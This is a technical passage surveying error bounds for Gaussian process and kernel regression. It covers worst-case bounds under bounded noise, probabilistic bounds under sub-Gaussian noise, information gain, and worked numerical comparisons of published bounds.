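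If f is a draw from the prior and the measurements are exact, then **y**ᵀK⁻¹**y**, the square of the lower limit on ‖f‖ given earlier, is the sum of the squares of n independent standard normal variables, so its mean is n. The lower limit is therefore about √n wherever the inputs are, which is 5 after 25 measurements and 100 after 10,000, and it will eventually exceed any assumed B.

Draws from a squared-exponential prior belong to spaces only slightly larger than the RKHS, while draws from a Matérn prior in d dimensions are less smooth than functions in the RKHS by d/2 derivatives. Kanagawa and colleagues conclude that modelling the true function as a draw does not contradict modelling it with functions in the RKHS, because those functions can approximate a draw well.

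The difference matters for error bounds, however, because a theorem that assumes ‖f‖ ≤ B does not apply to a draw, which has no finite norm. A bound that holds for 95% of draws may also fail for any given function in the RKHS, because the RKHS as a whole has prior probability zero. Srinivas and colleagues prove a result under each assumption and point out that neither covers the other.

### One system and a chosen prior

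The probability in these bounds is over functions drawn from the prior, but an engineer with a single machine has only one f. In their 2023 paper, Lederer and colleagues acknowledge that if f has a low density under the prior, the region inside the bound can have a high prior probability and still not contain f. They do not consider this a serious restriction, because a user can tune the kernel or recalibrate the model after training. But tuning relies on data, which do not determine f between the measured inputs.

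Lederer and colleagues also argue that the assumption admits far more functions than a norm bound does, and that with a squared-exponential kernel the possible draws include every continuous function. The second claim is true only in the sense that draws can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. The draws have derivatives of every order with probability one, so a response with a sharp corner, such as |x|, is not a typical draw.

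The stronger defence is that engineers can relate a prior to physical knowledge. Lederer and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that a suitable B can be hard to find even when f is known, whereas the parameters of a squared-exponential prior relate directly to the function's size (through s) and steepness (through s/ℓ). Engineers often know roughly how large and how steep a physical response can be.

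The 2021 paper uses such knowledge to constrain the likelihood fit. It allows only parameters for which the theoretical limits on a draw's maximum and slope are at least as large as the values the engineer expects. These constraints are weak because the theoretical limits are loose. In the worked example with amplitude 1, the theoretical limit on the maximum over the interval is 31 with 95% probability, while Rice's formula gives about 2.2. An engineer who knows that f can reach 5 would therefore exclude only amplitudes below 0.16. The fit to the two zeros, which would otherwise drive the amplitude to zero, then stops at 0.16. The function of norm 5 still lies far outside the resulting 95% interval at x = 1, which is ±0.27.

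Lederer and colleagues tested the constraints with 1,000 random choices of kernel parameters for a smooth function of two inputs. The constraints clearly shrank the part of the region where the uniform bound failed, but did not eliminate it. The assumed limits were slightly below the function's true extremes, and meeting the constraints does not ensure that the prior suits the function.

The engineer can also set the amplitude directly. If values of 4 or 5 would not be surprising, an amplitude of 3 makes more sense than 1, and the 95% interval at x = 1 becomes ±5.04, which includes the function of norm 5. The best basis for this choice is a record of similar functions. For example, Srinivas and colleagues had temperature readings from 46 sensors in a building over five days. They estimated the kernel from the first two-thirds of the readings and treated the rest as new functions, which they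 searched for the warmest place.

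## Bounds from the norm of the true function when noise is absent or bounded

We can also treat f as fixed, rather than as a random draw, and assume that its RKHS norm is at most a known number B. If the measurements are exact, or their errors have a known maximum size, the resulting error bound holds with certainty.

### The central inequality and its proof

With exact data, for every function f in the RKHS and every input x,

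|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖σ(x).

The proof uses the inner product of the RKHS. For two finite sums of kernels, g with coefficients aᵢ and centres xᵢ, and h with coefficients bⱼ and centres zⱼ, it is

⟨g, h⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ).

Setting h = g gives the squared norm ‖g‖². Setting h = k(·, x), the kernel centred on x, gives Σᵢ aᵢk(xᵢ, x), which is g(x). This identity, ⟨g, k(·, x)⟩ = g(x), is called the reproducing property, and it holds for every function in the space. The proof also needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |⟨g, h⟩| ≤ ‖g‖‖h‖, which holds for any inner product.

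1. With exact data, the prediction is μ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢf(xᵢ), where **w** = K⁻¹**k**(x). The error is therefore f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢf(xᵢ).
2. By the reproducing property, each function value is an inner product with f. Collecting the terms gives f(x) − μ(x) = ⟨f, r⟩, where r = k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢk(·, xᵢ).
3. By Cauchy–Schwarz, |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖‖r‖.
4. The double sum for the norm gives ‖r‖² = k(x, x) − 2**w**ᵀ**k**(x) + **w**ᵀK**w** = σ²(x).

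The expression in the last step also gave the mean squared error over draws from the prior earlier. Here σ(x) is the largest possible error if f has norm at most 1, and Kanagawa and colleagues derive both interpretations from a single theorem. A function of norm 1 always stays within the band μ ± σ, whereas a draw from the prior lies outside it at a given input 32% of the time. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) describes σ(x) geometrically as the shortest distance, in the RKHS norm, from the kernel centred on x to any weighted sum of the kernels centred on the data. When x is near a measurement, such a sum can closely match the kernel centred on x, so σ(x) is small.

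Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when f is a multiple of r. The norm-5 function in the worked example is a multiple of r for x = 1, so its error there equals the bound, 5 × 0.857 = 4.28. At x = 0.5 its error is 2.68, below the bound of 3.10, which a different function of norm 5 attains.

The proof uses the same ‖f‖ at every x, so the bound holds for all x simultaneously without a grid or union bound. But the model provides only σ(x), and the other factor, ‖f‖, has to be obtained separately.

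### A sharper factor from the observed values

The bound ‖f‖σ(x) ignores what the observations reveal about f. The function r is zero at every measured input, so its inner product with μ, a sum of kernels centred on those inputs, is also zero. Step 2 therefore still holds with f − μ in place of f. Since ‖f − μ‖² = ‖f‖² − ‖μ‖², as shown earlier, the bound becomes

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)√(B² − ‖μ‖²), with ‖μ‖² = **y**ᵀK⁻¹**y**.

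Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, describe this as a known result that few people use. Their proof imagines one more exact measurement, at x itself. The smallest squared norm that fits all n + 1 values is then

‖μ‖² + (f(x) − μ(x))²/σ²(x),

and it cannot exceed B². In effect, f has a budget of B². Fitting the data uses up ‖μ‖² of it, and only the remainder is available for a departure from the prediction. In the worked example both observations are zero, so the whole budget remains, and the norm-5 function spends it all at x = 1, since 4.28²/0.734 = 25.

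Suppose the measurements at x = 0 and x = 2 return 0 and 4, and B = 5. Then ‖μ‖² is 16.0, the factor falls from 5 to 3.0, and the bound at x = 1 falls from 4.28 to 2.57. The prediction there is 1.44, so f(1) lies between −1.12 and 4.01.

Maddalena and colleagues also prove that a new exact measurement never extends this interval in either direction. It can extend the simpler interval μ(x) ± Bσ(x). With only the measurement at x = 0, both intervals run from −4.65 to 4.65 at x = 1. After the second measurement, the simpler interval extends up to 5.73, although the first measurement had already ruled out values above 4.65.

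With the sharper factor, large observed values make the interval narrower because they account for more of the norm that B allows. If the second measurement were 4.9, the bound at x = 1 would be only 0.85. An assumed B that is only slightly too small can therefore produce a narrow interval that misses the true value while the data are still consistent with B.

### Separating interpolation error from noise error

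Suppose now that each measurement has an unknown error of at most ε̄, so |εᵢ| ≤ ε̄. The errors need not be random or independent. The modelling error still splits into the smoothing bias and the weighted noise, with weights **w** = (K + λI)⁻¹**k**(x). The proof above also bounds the bias, by B times the norm of k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢk(·, xᵢ). The square of that norm is now σ²(x) − λΣᵢwᵢ². The noise does most damage when every error has its full size and the least favourable sign. Together,

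|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B√(σ²(x) − λΣᵢwᵢ²) + ε̄Σᵢ|wᵢ|.

Teutsch and colleagues use the same first term in their bounds for random noise. In this setting λ can be chosen freely, because the proof does not use a noise variance.

Maddalena and colleagues split the error differently, starting from the curve that would pass through the exact values f(xᵢ). Their bound adds three terms: the error of that curve, the most that noise could change it, and the difference between the smoothed prediction μ and the curve through the noisy data. The first term is again σ(x) times the square root of a remaining budget. The exact values are unknown, so the bound uses the largest budget that the noise limit allows, which is found by solving one small optimisation problem per data set.

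The middle term can be large because its weights, K⁻¹**k**(x), include no smoothing. With the worked example's kernel, measurements at x = 0 and x = 0.1 have weights of −3.66 and 4.07 in the prediction at x = 1, so errors of at most 0.1 can change the prediction by up to 0.77. With the measurement at 0.1 alone, the weight is 0.44 and the largest change is 0.04. Two measurements close together determine a slope, and extending that slope to a distant input magnifies their errors. Setting λ = 0.1 shrinks the weights to −0.16 and 0.54 and the largest change to 0.07, but increases the smoothing bias.

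The same effect appeared in a two-dimensional test by Maddalena and colleagues, with 625 measurements and errors of up to 0.5. The average bound was 2.10 when the measurements were on a regular grid and 3.60 when they were at random positions, with high peaks near the border. Adding 44 points along the border to the random set lowered its average to 2.66. A new measurement can therefore widen this bound at some inputs. But the old and new intervals are both certain to contain f(x), so their overlap is too, and a user can keep that instead.

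Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, keep the smoothed weights throughout. Their bound is

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)√(B² − c) + ε̄Σᵢ|wᵢ|,

where c is the smallest value of (**y** − **v**)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹(**y** − **v**) over all lists of errors **v** within the noise limit. It is the part of the budget that the data must have used, whatever the errors were. The bound holds for any positive λ, whereas an earlier one by Hashimoto and colleagues requires λ = ε̄².

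Reed and colleagues compared their bound with the earlier one on simulated systems, averaging over 10,000 test points and summing the bounds for the separate outputs. For a linear system with two inputs, their bound was 0.86 and the earlier one 1.45, while the actual error was about 0.05. For a car model with five inputs, their bound was 10.33 and the earlier one 11.7, with actual errors of 0.51 and 0.30 respectively. The improvement depended on λ: reducing √λ from a fifth to a tenth of the noise limit raised their bound for the car to 13.0. Even the better bounds were 14 to 20 times the actual error of the same model. Some of that gap is unavoidable because a worst-case bound has to cover functions less favourable than the one tested.

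Some of it is avoidable, however. In the worked example, both observations are 0. If each could be wrong by as much as 1 and B = 5, the bound of Reed and colleagues lies between 5.00 and 5.02 for every λ. Without any data, f(1) could be as large as 5, so by this bound the two observations are worthless. One reason is that σ²(x) already includes the noise term λΣᵢwᵢ², and the bound adds the noise again. A very small λ removes the double counting, but it also makes the weights larger. The first bound in this subsection avoids the double counting and gives 4.84 for λ = 1.

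### The optimal bound

The narrowest valid interval for f(x) runs from the smallest to the largest value at x among all functions that have norm at most B and fit the data to within the noise limit. Every value in between belongs to one of these functions, so a narrower interval based on the same information could exclude the true value.

Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, compute this interval by convex optimisation when each measurement error has its own limit. Lahr and colleagues solve a related problem in their 2025 paper, where the limit applies to the total energy of the noise:

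Σᵢ εᵢ² ≤ Γ².

If each of n errors is at most ε̄, the energy limit holds with Γ² = nε̄². It is the weaker assumption, because it also allows a single error of √n ε̄ when all the others are zero.

The search covers infinitely many functions, but the worst one is always a sum of n + 1 kernels, centred on the n measured inputs and on x. That leaves a finite problem with two constraints, one on f and one on the noise. Lahr and colleagues first merge the two into one. For any positive number λ, a function and a list of errors that satisfy both limits also satisfy

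‖f‖² + Σᵢ εᵢ²/λ ≤ B² + Γ²/λ.

The merged constraint admits more functions, so the largest value of f(x) under it is at least as large as the true upper end. It is also easy to compute. We can treat f and the noise together as one object in a larger space, with the left side as its squared norm. The observations are exact measurements of this object, so the argument for exact data applies, with B² + Γ²/λ as the budget. The result is

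f(x) ≤ μ(x) + βσ(x), with β² = B² + Γ²/λ − **y**ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹**y**,

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the usual posterior mean and standard deviation for an assumed noise variance of λ. (*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) uses a similar larger space to read the posterior variance as a worst-case error when data are noisy. Lahr and colleagues point out that the resulting bound covers the sum of function and noise, and not f itself.)

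The table applies this formula at x = 1 in the example with two observations of 0, a noise limit of 1 for each (so Γ² = 2) and B = 5.

| λ | σ(1) | β | Upper limit on f(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.858 | 15.00 | 12.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.871 | 6.71 | 5.84 |
| 0.96 | 0.929 | 5.20 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 5.02 | 4.96 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Every row gives a valid upper limit on f(1), so f(1) cannot exceed the smallest, 4.84. It can reach that limit, because the function of norm 5 that equals 1 at both measured inputs and is as large as possible at x = 1 has f(1) = 4.84, and errors of −1 would make both measurements zero.

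Lahr and colleagues prove that the smallest limit over all λ equals the largest value that any permitted function attains. This is an instance of duality, in which the maximum in one problem equals the minimum in a related problem. Here it replaces a search over functions with a search over a single number. A search that stops early still returns a valid bound, though a wider one than necessary. In this search, λ is a setting that tightens the bound and no longer an estimate of the noise variance. Its best value varies with x and can differ between the upper and lower ends of the interval.

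At some inputs the best λ is infinite or zero, and the bound then has a simple form.

As λ tends to infinity, the bound approaches B√k(x, x), the bound that applied before any data. This is the optimal bound when the noise limit is so large that noise could account for all the observations, whatever f is. In the example, the function of norm 5 with the largest value at x = 1 is 5k(·, 1), which equals 1.84 at both measured inputs. If the noise limit is 1.84 or more, two readings of 0 are compatible with this function, so they do not reduce the largest possible value of f(1).

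As λ approaches zero, only the noise limit matters. This usually happens at a measured input, where the upper end is the observed value plus Γ if B is large enough to allow it. At x = 0 in the example, this gives √2 ≈ 1.41. The individual limits would give 1, and the value here is larger because only an energy limit is assumed. The same case can arise at other inputs if f has a fixed, finite set of unknown coefficients, as a straight line does. The formula then gives a bound for linear regression that Fogel published in 1979.

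### Several outputs and direction-dependent noise

Many systems have several outputs whose noise may be related. Wind, for example, disturbs a drone's horizontal and vertical acceleration together, and is usually stronger horizontally. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) extends the optimal bound to such cases. The user can describe the noise with any number of ellipsoids, each of which limits a weighted sum of squares and products of the errors. One ellipsoid around all the errors gives the energy limit, and one per measurement gives individual limits, so the new result includes both earlier optimal bounds.

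The method is the same, except that each ellipsoid has its own noise parameter λⱼ, and the search for the best bound covers all of them. The function to minimise is smooth, and any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum, so ordinary gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor solution. However, the minimum may lie at infinity for some parameters, which makes convergence slow.

The extension also explains why some older bounds are valid but loose. They use the same expression but fix every noise parameter, at ε̄² in the bound of Hashimoto and colleagues and at nε̄² in another published bound, so they don't adapt to the input.

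Lahr and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The task was to learn two components of its acceleration as functions of its tilt angle. The wind force stayed within an ellipse that extended 4.0 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Because the acceleration is measured along the drone's own axes, this ellipse rotates with the tilt angle. Methods that accept only one limit for all measurements had to use 4.0 in all directions.

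In the table, a suboptimality of 0 means the bound is optimal for the ellipse, and 1 means it is no better than the bound without data. Each entry is an average over 50 tilt angles and both ends of the interval for both components. "Exact solver" refers to standard convex optimisation software, and "gradient descent" refers to the new method after 100 steps.

| Method and noise description | Suboptimality, 100 points | Time, 100 points | Suboptimality, 1,000 points | Time, 1,000 points |
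|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, ellipse | 0.00 | 0.66 s | 0.00 | 303 s |
| Gradient descent, ellipse | 0.00 | 1.46 s | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
| Exact solver, single limit | 0.22 | 0.19 s | 0.19 | 34 s |
| Scharnhorst and colleagues, single limit | 0.22 | 0.02 s | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
| Gradient descent, single limit | 0.23 | 0.76 s | 0.37 | 1.1 s |
| Reed and colleagues, single limit | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

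Knowing the shape of the ellipse reduced suboptimality by about 0.2. The closed formula of Reed and colleagues was by far the fastest method at 1,000 points but missed about 70% of the narrowing that the data allowed. Its worst suboptimality was 2.09, at 100 points, where ignoring the data would have given a narrower interval.

With 100 points, gradient descent almost always reached the optimum, but with 1,000 it did not, because more than 95% of the best noise parameters were infinite. At that size, Scharnhorst and colleagues' algorithm was nearly as good and took about half the time, even though it used the cruder description of the wind. The stronger argument for the new method is that its search has no constraints, so a controller that already optimises its next action can adjust the noise parameters in the same calculation, and the bound remains valid at every step.

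The simulated wind also suited bounds of this kind. It always blew as strongly as the ellipse allowed in its direction, and errors that reach their limits give more information about f than errors that stay well inside them.

### The cost of a worst-case guarantee

A worst-case bound has to allow for errors that all point the same way, even if random noise would be unlikely to produce them. Lahr and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using 1,000 random functions of norm 1 and independent errors of at most 0.01. They compared the area between the upper and lower worst-case bounds with the area for a standard 99% bound for random noise. With few measurements, the worst-case bounds were much narrower. Beyond a certain number of measurements, they stopped narrowing, while the probabilistic bound continued to narrow.

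Suppose, for example, that someone takes 100 measurements so close together that f is practically constant across them, and knows that no error exceeds 0.1 in size. The errors are in fact spread evenly, either from −0.1 to 0.1 or only from −0.05 to 0.05. The table gives the typical half-width of the interval for f under three assumptions.

| Assumption about the errors | Errors up to 0.1 | Errors up to 0.05 |
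|---|---|---|
| Each is at most 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.051 |
| Their squares add up to at most 1 | 0.082 | 0.096 |
| Independent with mean zero (95% interval) | 0.011 | 0.006 |

Repeating the measurement barely tightens the bound from an energy limit, because the average of all the readings can still be wrong by almost 0.1. Limiting each reading's error separately can give a much tighter bound. The true value must then lie within 0.1 of both the highest and the lowest reading, and when errors often come close to the limit, this leaves an interval even narrower than the one from averaging. If the limit is twice as large as the actual errors, that advantage disappears. A worst-case bound is therefore wide mainly when the stated limit is loose or applies only to the total.

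When Reed and colleagues also assumed independent random errors with mean zero, and allowed a 5% chance of failure at each input, the average bound in their simulations fell from 0.86 to 0.57 for the linear system and from 10.33 to 5.60 for the car.

But that assumption fails if, for example, a badly calibrated sensor adds 0.05 to every reading in the second column. The averaging interval is then centred 0.05 too high and almost never contains the true value. Both worst-case intervals still contain it, because no error exceeds 0.1. Worst-case bounds also hold for any subset of the data, even one chosen after seeing the values, which helps when a data set is too large to process in full. Lahr and colleagues noted in 2026 that the usual probabilistic bounds lack this property.

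Some noise, such as normally distributed noise, has no maximum size, so the engineer can only choose a limit that the errors are unlikely to exceed. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the limit has to be about 0.35 for all of 100 measurements to stay within it with 95% probability, and it has to rise with the number of measurements to keep that probability. The guarantee is then no longer certain, and the interval still allows for the worst arrangement of errors within the limit.

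## Bounds from the norm of the true function when noise is random

The bounds in this section use the fact that random errors partly cancel, but they fail with a small probability δ. The function f is still fixed, with ‖f‖ ≤ B, and the probability is over the noise alone.

The usual assumption is that the noise is sub-Gaussian with a known scale R, which means that

E[exp(sεᵢ)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for every number s.

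Mean-zero noise satisfies this if it is normal with standard deviation R or always stays between −R and R. Many of the theorems require the inequality to hold conditional on everything that happened before measurement i, which allows an algorithm to use earlier results to choose its next input.

### The first bound and the information gain

Srinivas and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind for Gaussian processes, for noise that never exceeds √λ in size. After n measurements, their scaling factor is

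β = √(2B² + 300γₙ ln³((n + 1)/δ)).

The new quantity is γₙ, the maximum information gain. The information gain of a set of measurements is the amount by which they reduce the uncertainty about f, measured as entropy. For a Gaussian process it equals

½ ln det(I + K/λ),

and γₙ is the largest value that any n inputs in the region can produce. The calculation uses the model's prior and normal noise, but the theorem doesn't need either to be correct. The gain can also be added up one measurement at a time. Measurement i contributes ½ ln(1 + σ²(xᵢ)/λ), where σ²(xᵢ) is the variance just before it, so a measurement in an unexplored place contributes more than a repeated one. With the worked example's kernel and λ = 0.01, the measurements at x = 0 and x = 2 have a gain of 4.61. Two measurements at the same input would have a gain of 2.65.

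*Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* calls this bound "quite loose". In the example, with noise of at most 0.1, B = 5, δ = 0.01 and the region from 0 to 2, the formula gives β ≈ 507 and a bound of about 435 at x = 1, even though the function cannot exceed 5 anywhere.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, replaced the formula with

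β = B + R√(2(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

which allows any sub-Gaussian noise and has much smaller constants. It requires an assumed noise variance λ of at least about 1, whatever the real noise is. With λ = 1, the example has γ₂ = 0.69, β = 5.35 and σ(1) = 0.931, so the bound at x = 1 is 4.98.

Both formulas need γₙ, but Srinivas and colleagues note that finding the n inputs that attain it is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Always measuring where σ(x) is largest achieves at least 63% of the maximum, so dividing the resulting gain by 0.63 gives an upper limit on γₙ. Otherwise users rely on growth rates. For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, γₙ grows no faster than a constant times (ln n)^(d+1). Fiedler and colleagues point out that a controller needs an actual number, which a rate with an unknown constant does not supply.

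The growth of γₙ also weakens the guarantees these bounds give for search. GP-UCB, the algorithm that Srinivas and colleagues analysed, always tries the input with the largest μ(x) + βσ(x). Its regret is the total by which its choices fall short of the best input. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) gives the bounds on regret after T steps, up to logarithmic factors, as √(γ_T T) if f is a draw from the prior and γ_T√T if f has a bounded norm. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2 and two inputs, the rate that Chowdhury and Gopalan quote allows γ_T to grow like T^0.67. The second bound then grows like T^1.17, which is useless because regret can never grow faster than T. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) notes that Chowdhury and Gopalan's improvement left this gap open for certain kernels.

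### Why the determinant of the kernel matrix is enough

The proof shows that an engineer who already has the data can use the gain of the actual inputs instead of the maximum gain over all possible inputs.

1. The error is the smoothing bias minus the weighted noise Σwᵢεᵢ. The bias is at most Bσ(x), by the argument for exact data.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted noise is at most (σ(x)/√λ)√Q, where Q = **ε**ᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹**ε** and **ε** is the list of errors. Q does not depend on x, so a single limit on Q covers every input at once and no grid is needed.
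3. For any fixed list of numbers **v**, sub-Gaussian noise satisfies E[exp(**v**ᵀ**ε**/R − ‖**v**‖²/2)] ≤ 1. Averaging this over normally distributed **v** with covariance K/λ gives

   E[exp(Q/(2R²)) / √det(I + K/λ)] ≤ 1.

4. A nonnegative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ (Markov's inequality). Taking logarithms, Q ≤ R²[ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)] with probability at least 1 − δ.

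Putting the steps together gives |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x, with

β = B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The determinant comes from the averaging in step 3. Its logarithm is twice the information gain, so the formula resembles Chowdhury and Gopalan's, with the gain from the actual inputs in place of γₙ. The steps above treat the inputs as fixed, but the argument extends to inputs that depend on earlier results. As measurements arrive, the quantity inside the expectation in step 3 never increases on average. By a standard result on such sequences, the bound then holds for all sample sizes at once, without dividing δ among them.

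In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues traced this bound to Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis. It is tighter than the 2017 bound, but few people in machine learning have used it, and others have since rediscovered it. Chowdhury and Gopalan cite an earlier version for finite-dimensional problems and say that its averaging argument fails in infinite dimensions, so they average over two random objects instead.

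Fiedler and colleagues derived nearly the same formula in 2021 by leaving γₙ out of Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof. The two formulas are identical for λ below 1. Their original version left out the division by √λ and a factor in the determinant, errors they later corrected. In the example below, the uncorrected formula gives 4.57 at x = 1 instead of 7.98.

The 2024 paper also has a misprint: one line has 2 ln det(I + K/λ) under the root, and the next has ln det(I + K/λ). The derivation above confirms the version without the 2, which also appears in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*. The version with the 2 would give 8.81 in the example.

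### The worked example with noise

Suppose the two measurements at x = 0 and x = 2 are again both 0, but now have sub-Gaussian noise of scale R = 0.1. Let λ = R² = 0.01, B = 5 and δ = 0.01.

The diagonal of K + λI is 1.01 and the other entries are 0.018. At x = 1, each weight is 0.368/(1.01 + 0.018) = 0.358, so

σ²(1) = 1 − 2 × 0.368 × 0.358 = 0.737, and σ(1) = 0.858.

The prediction is still zero, and two standard deviations come to 1.72. For the thesis bound,

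- det(I + K/λ) = 101² − 1.83² ≈ 10,198, and its logarithm is 9.23;
- 2 ln(1/δ) = 9.21;
- β = 5 + (0.1/0.1) × √(9.23 + 9.21) = 5 + 4.29 = 9.29;
- βσ(1) = 9.29 × 0.858 = 7.98.

The norm assumption alone implies that f(1) lies between −5 and 5, so here the bound is looser than the one we would have without data. The noise accounts for almost half of β, although the measurements are accurate to about 0.1.

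### Separating the noise from unexplored regions

Step 2 makes the bound too loose far from the data because it expresses the effect of the noise as a multiple of σ(x). The weights wᵢ are practically zero there, so the noise barely affects the prediction, but σ(x) is at its largest and the formula still multiplies it by the full noise factor. At x = 10, the thesis bound is 9.29, even though the prediction is zero and |f(10)| is at most 5.

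Teutsch and colleagues keep the two sources of error apart. Their bound is

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Bσ̃(x) + (a bound on |Σwᵢεᵢ|), with σ̃(x) = √(σ²(x) − λΣwᵢ²).

The first term is the previous section's bound on smoothing bias, which is large where there are no measurements. The second term is small there and matters mainly near the data.

At a single input the weights are known numbers, so the weighted noise is itself sub-Gaussian, with scale R‖**w**‖, where ‖**w**‖ = √(Σwᵢ²). With probability at least 1 − δ, its size is at most √(2 ln(2/δ)) R‖**w**‖. In the example at x = 1,

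- σ̃²(1) = 0.7368 − 0.01 × 2 × 0.358² = 0.7342, so Bσ̃(1) = 5 × 0.8569 = 4.284;
- ‖**w**‖ = 0.358 × √2 = 0.506, and √(2 ln 200) = 3.255, so the noise term is 3.255 × 0.1 × 0.506 = 0.165.

The total is 4.45, which can hardly be reduced. With normal noise, an interval around the prediction must be at least ±4.40 to give 99% coverage for the least favourable function of norm 5.

This bound is pointwise. To extend it to a whole region, Teutsch and colleagues use the grid technique described earlier, but only for the noise term. The multiplier becomes √(2 ln(4M(τ)/δ)), where M(τ) is the number of grid points, and a small term covers the gaps between them. To make the bound hold at every sample size, they also divide δ among the steps.

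One step in their proof assumes that no eigenvalue of (K + λI)⁻¹ exceeds 1, which is only guaranteed when λ ≥ 1. For smaller λ, the proof must be corrected by dividing one part of the gap term by λ. A finer grid compensates for this and increases the bound only slightly, because the number of grid points enters through a logarithm.

The 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues also contains a second bound with a separate noise term,

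Bσ(x) + R‖**w**‖√(n + 2√(n ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

It bounds |Σwᵢεᵢ| by ‖**w**‖ times the length of the noise vector. That length does not depend on x, so the bound holds for all x at once without a grid. However, the length grows like √n, even though most of the noise vector has no effect on the prediction at any one input.

The table compares the bounds in the example at a measured input, halfway between the measurements, and far from them. The uniform split bound covers the region from 0 to 10, with τ = 0.00003.

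| Bound | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 0.20 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| Teutsch and colleagues, pointwise | 0.37 | 4.45 | 5.00 |
| Teutsch and colleagues, uniform | 0.67 | 4.61 | 5.02 |
| Fiedler and colleagues, second bound, uniform | 0.91 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, uniform | 0.92 | 7.98 | 9.29 |

At x = 1, the error for the function of norm 5 from the earlier sections is 4.28, which is within every bound in the table except two standard deviations.

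Part of the thesis bound's disadvantage comes from setting λ equal to the noise variance. This is a common choice, but the theorem allows any positive λ. The next table shows the effect of changing λ at x = 1.

| λ | Abbasi-Yadkori | Teutsch and colleagues, pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.98 | 4.45 |
| 0.1 | 5.38 | 4.44 |
| 1 | 4.96 | 4.55 |

A larger λ shrinks the noise factor R/√λ but smooths the data more heavily. Even at the best λ, the thesis bound is about 4.95, barely below the limit of 5 that holds without data. The split bound hardly depends on λ here.

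The thesis bound still has an important advantage over the bound of Teutsch and colleagues, because it allows an optimisation algorithm to choose each input after seeing earlier results. Teutsch and colleagues treat the inputs as fixed. When the inputs depend on earlier results, the weights depend on the noise, and the calculation for a weighted sum with known weights no longer applies. The argument behind the second bound of Fiedler and colleagues also allows such choices if each error is independent of everything before it, because that argument uses only the total length of the noise vector. An engineer who collects all the data at inputs chosen in advance can use any of the three bounds.

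### Bounded, heavy-tailed and correlated noise

Since the noise has its own term, changing the noise assumption changes only that term. Teutsch and colleagues work out several cases, and the table applies their pointwise formulas at x = 1 in the example, where the bias term stays at 4.284. In the table, max|wᵢ| is the largest absolute weight, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is a matrix describing the scale and correlation of the errors.

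| What is known about the noise | Noise term | Value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, R = 0.1 | √(2 ln(2/δ)) R‖**w**‖ | 0.165 |
| At most m = 0.1 in size, s = 0.02 | ⅔ ln(2/δ) m max\|wᵢ\| + √(2 ln(2/δ)) s‖**w**‖ | 0.159 |
| Sub-Gaussian, R = 0.1, both errors always equal | √(2 ln(2/δ)) √(**w**ᵀC**w**) | 0.233 |
| Sub-exponential, ν = α = 0.1 | the larger of 2 ln(2/δ) α max\|wᵢ\| and √(2 ln(2/δ)) ν‖**w**‖ | 0.379 |
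| Only that s ≤ 0.1 | s‖**w**‖/√δ | 0.506 |

The formula for bounded noise helps most when many measurements share the weight. With 100 measurements of weight 0.01 each, it gives 0.010, compared with 0.033 from the sub-Gaussian formula with R = 0.1. The result is smaller because the formula accounts for typical errors being much smaller than the largest possible one. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) applies the same idea to the self-normalised approach, on which the thesis bound is based, with a variance limit that can depend on earlier data.

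Correlated errors cancel less than independent ones. If a sensor's error is the same in both readings, the noise term rises from 0.165 to 0.233, and the difference would be far greater with many readings. If the exact correlations are unknown, the user can replace C with any matrix known to be at least as large.

Sub-exponential noise has heavier tails than normal noise. For sub-exponential noise with parameters ν and α, the sub-Gaussian inequality, with ν in place of R, holds only for |s| < 1/α, where s is the number in the exponent. Teutsch and colleagues give errors in wind-power forecasts as an example.

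If only the variance of the noise is known, the pointwise bound is still usable but the uniform one is not. Chebyshev's inequality replaces the exponential tail bound, so the multiplier of R‖**w**‖ depends on the square root of the number of grid points instead of the logarithm. On the grid in the example, it rises from 6.0 to about 5,800. A coarser grid lowers the multiplier but widens the gaps between grid points.

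Truncation avoids this by setting any observation above a chosen level to zero before fitting the model, which bounds the remaining noise and restores the logarithm. The level has to rise with the number of measurements n, roughly as n^(1/4) when the second moment of the observations is bounded. It also depends on how large the observations can be, so the user needs a limit on f as well as on the noise.

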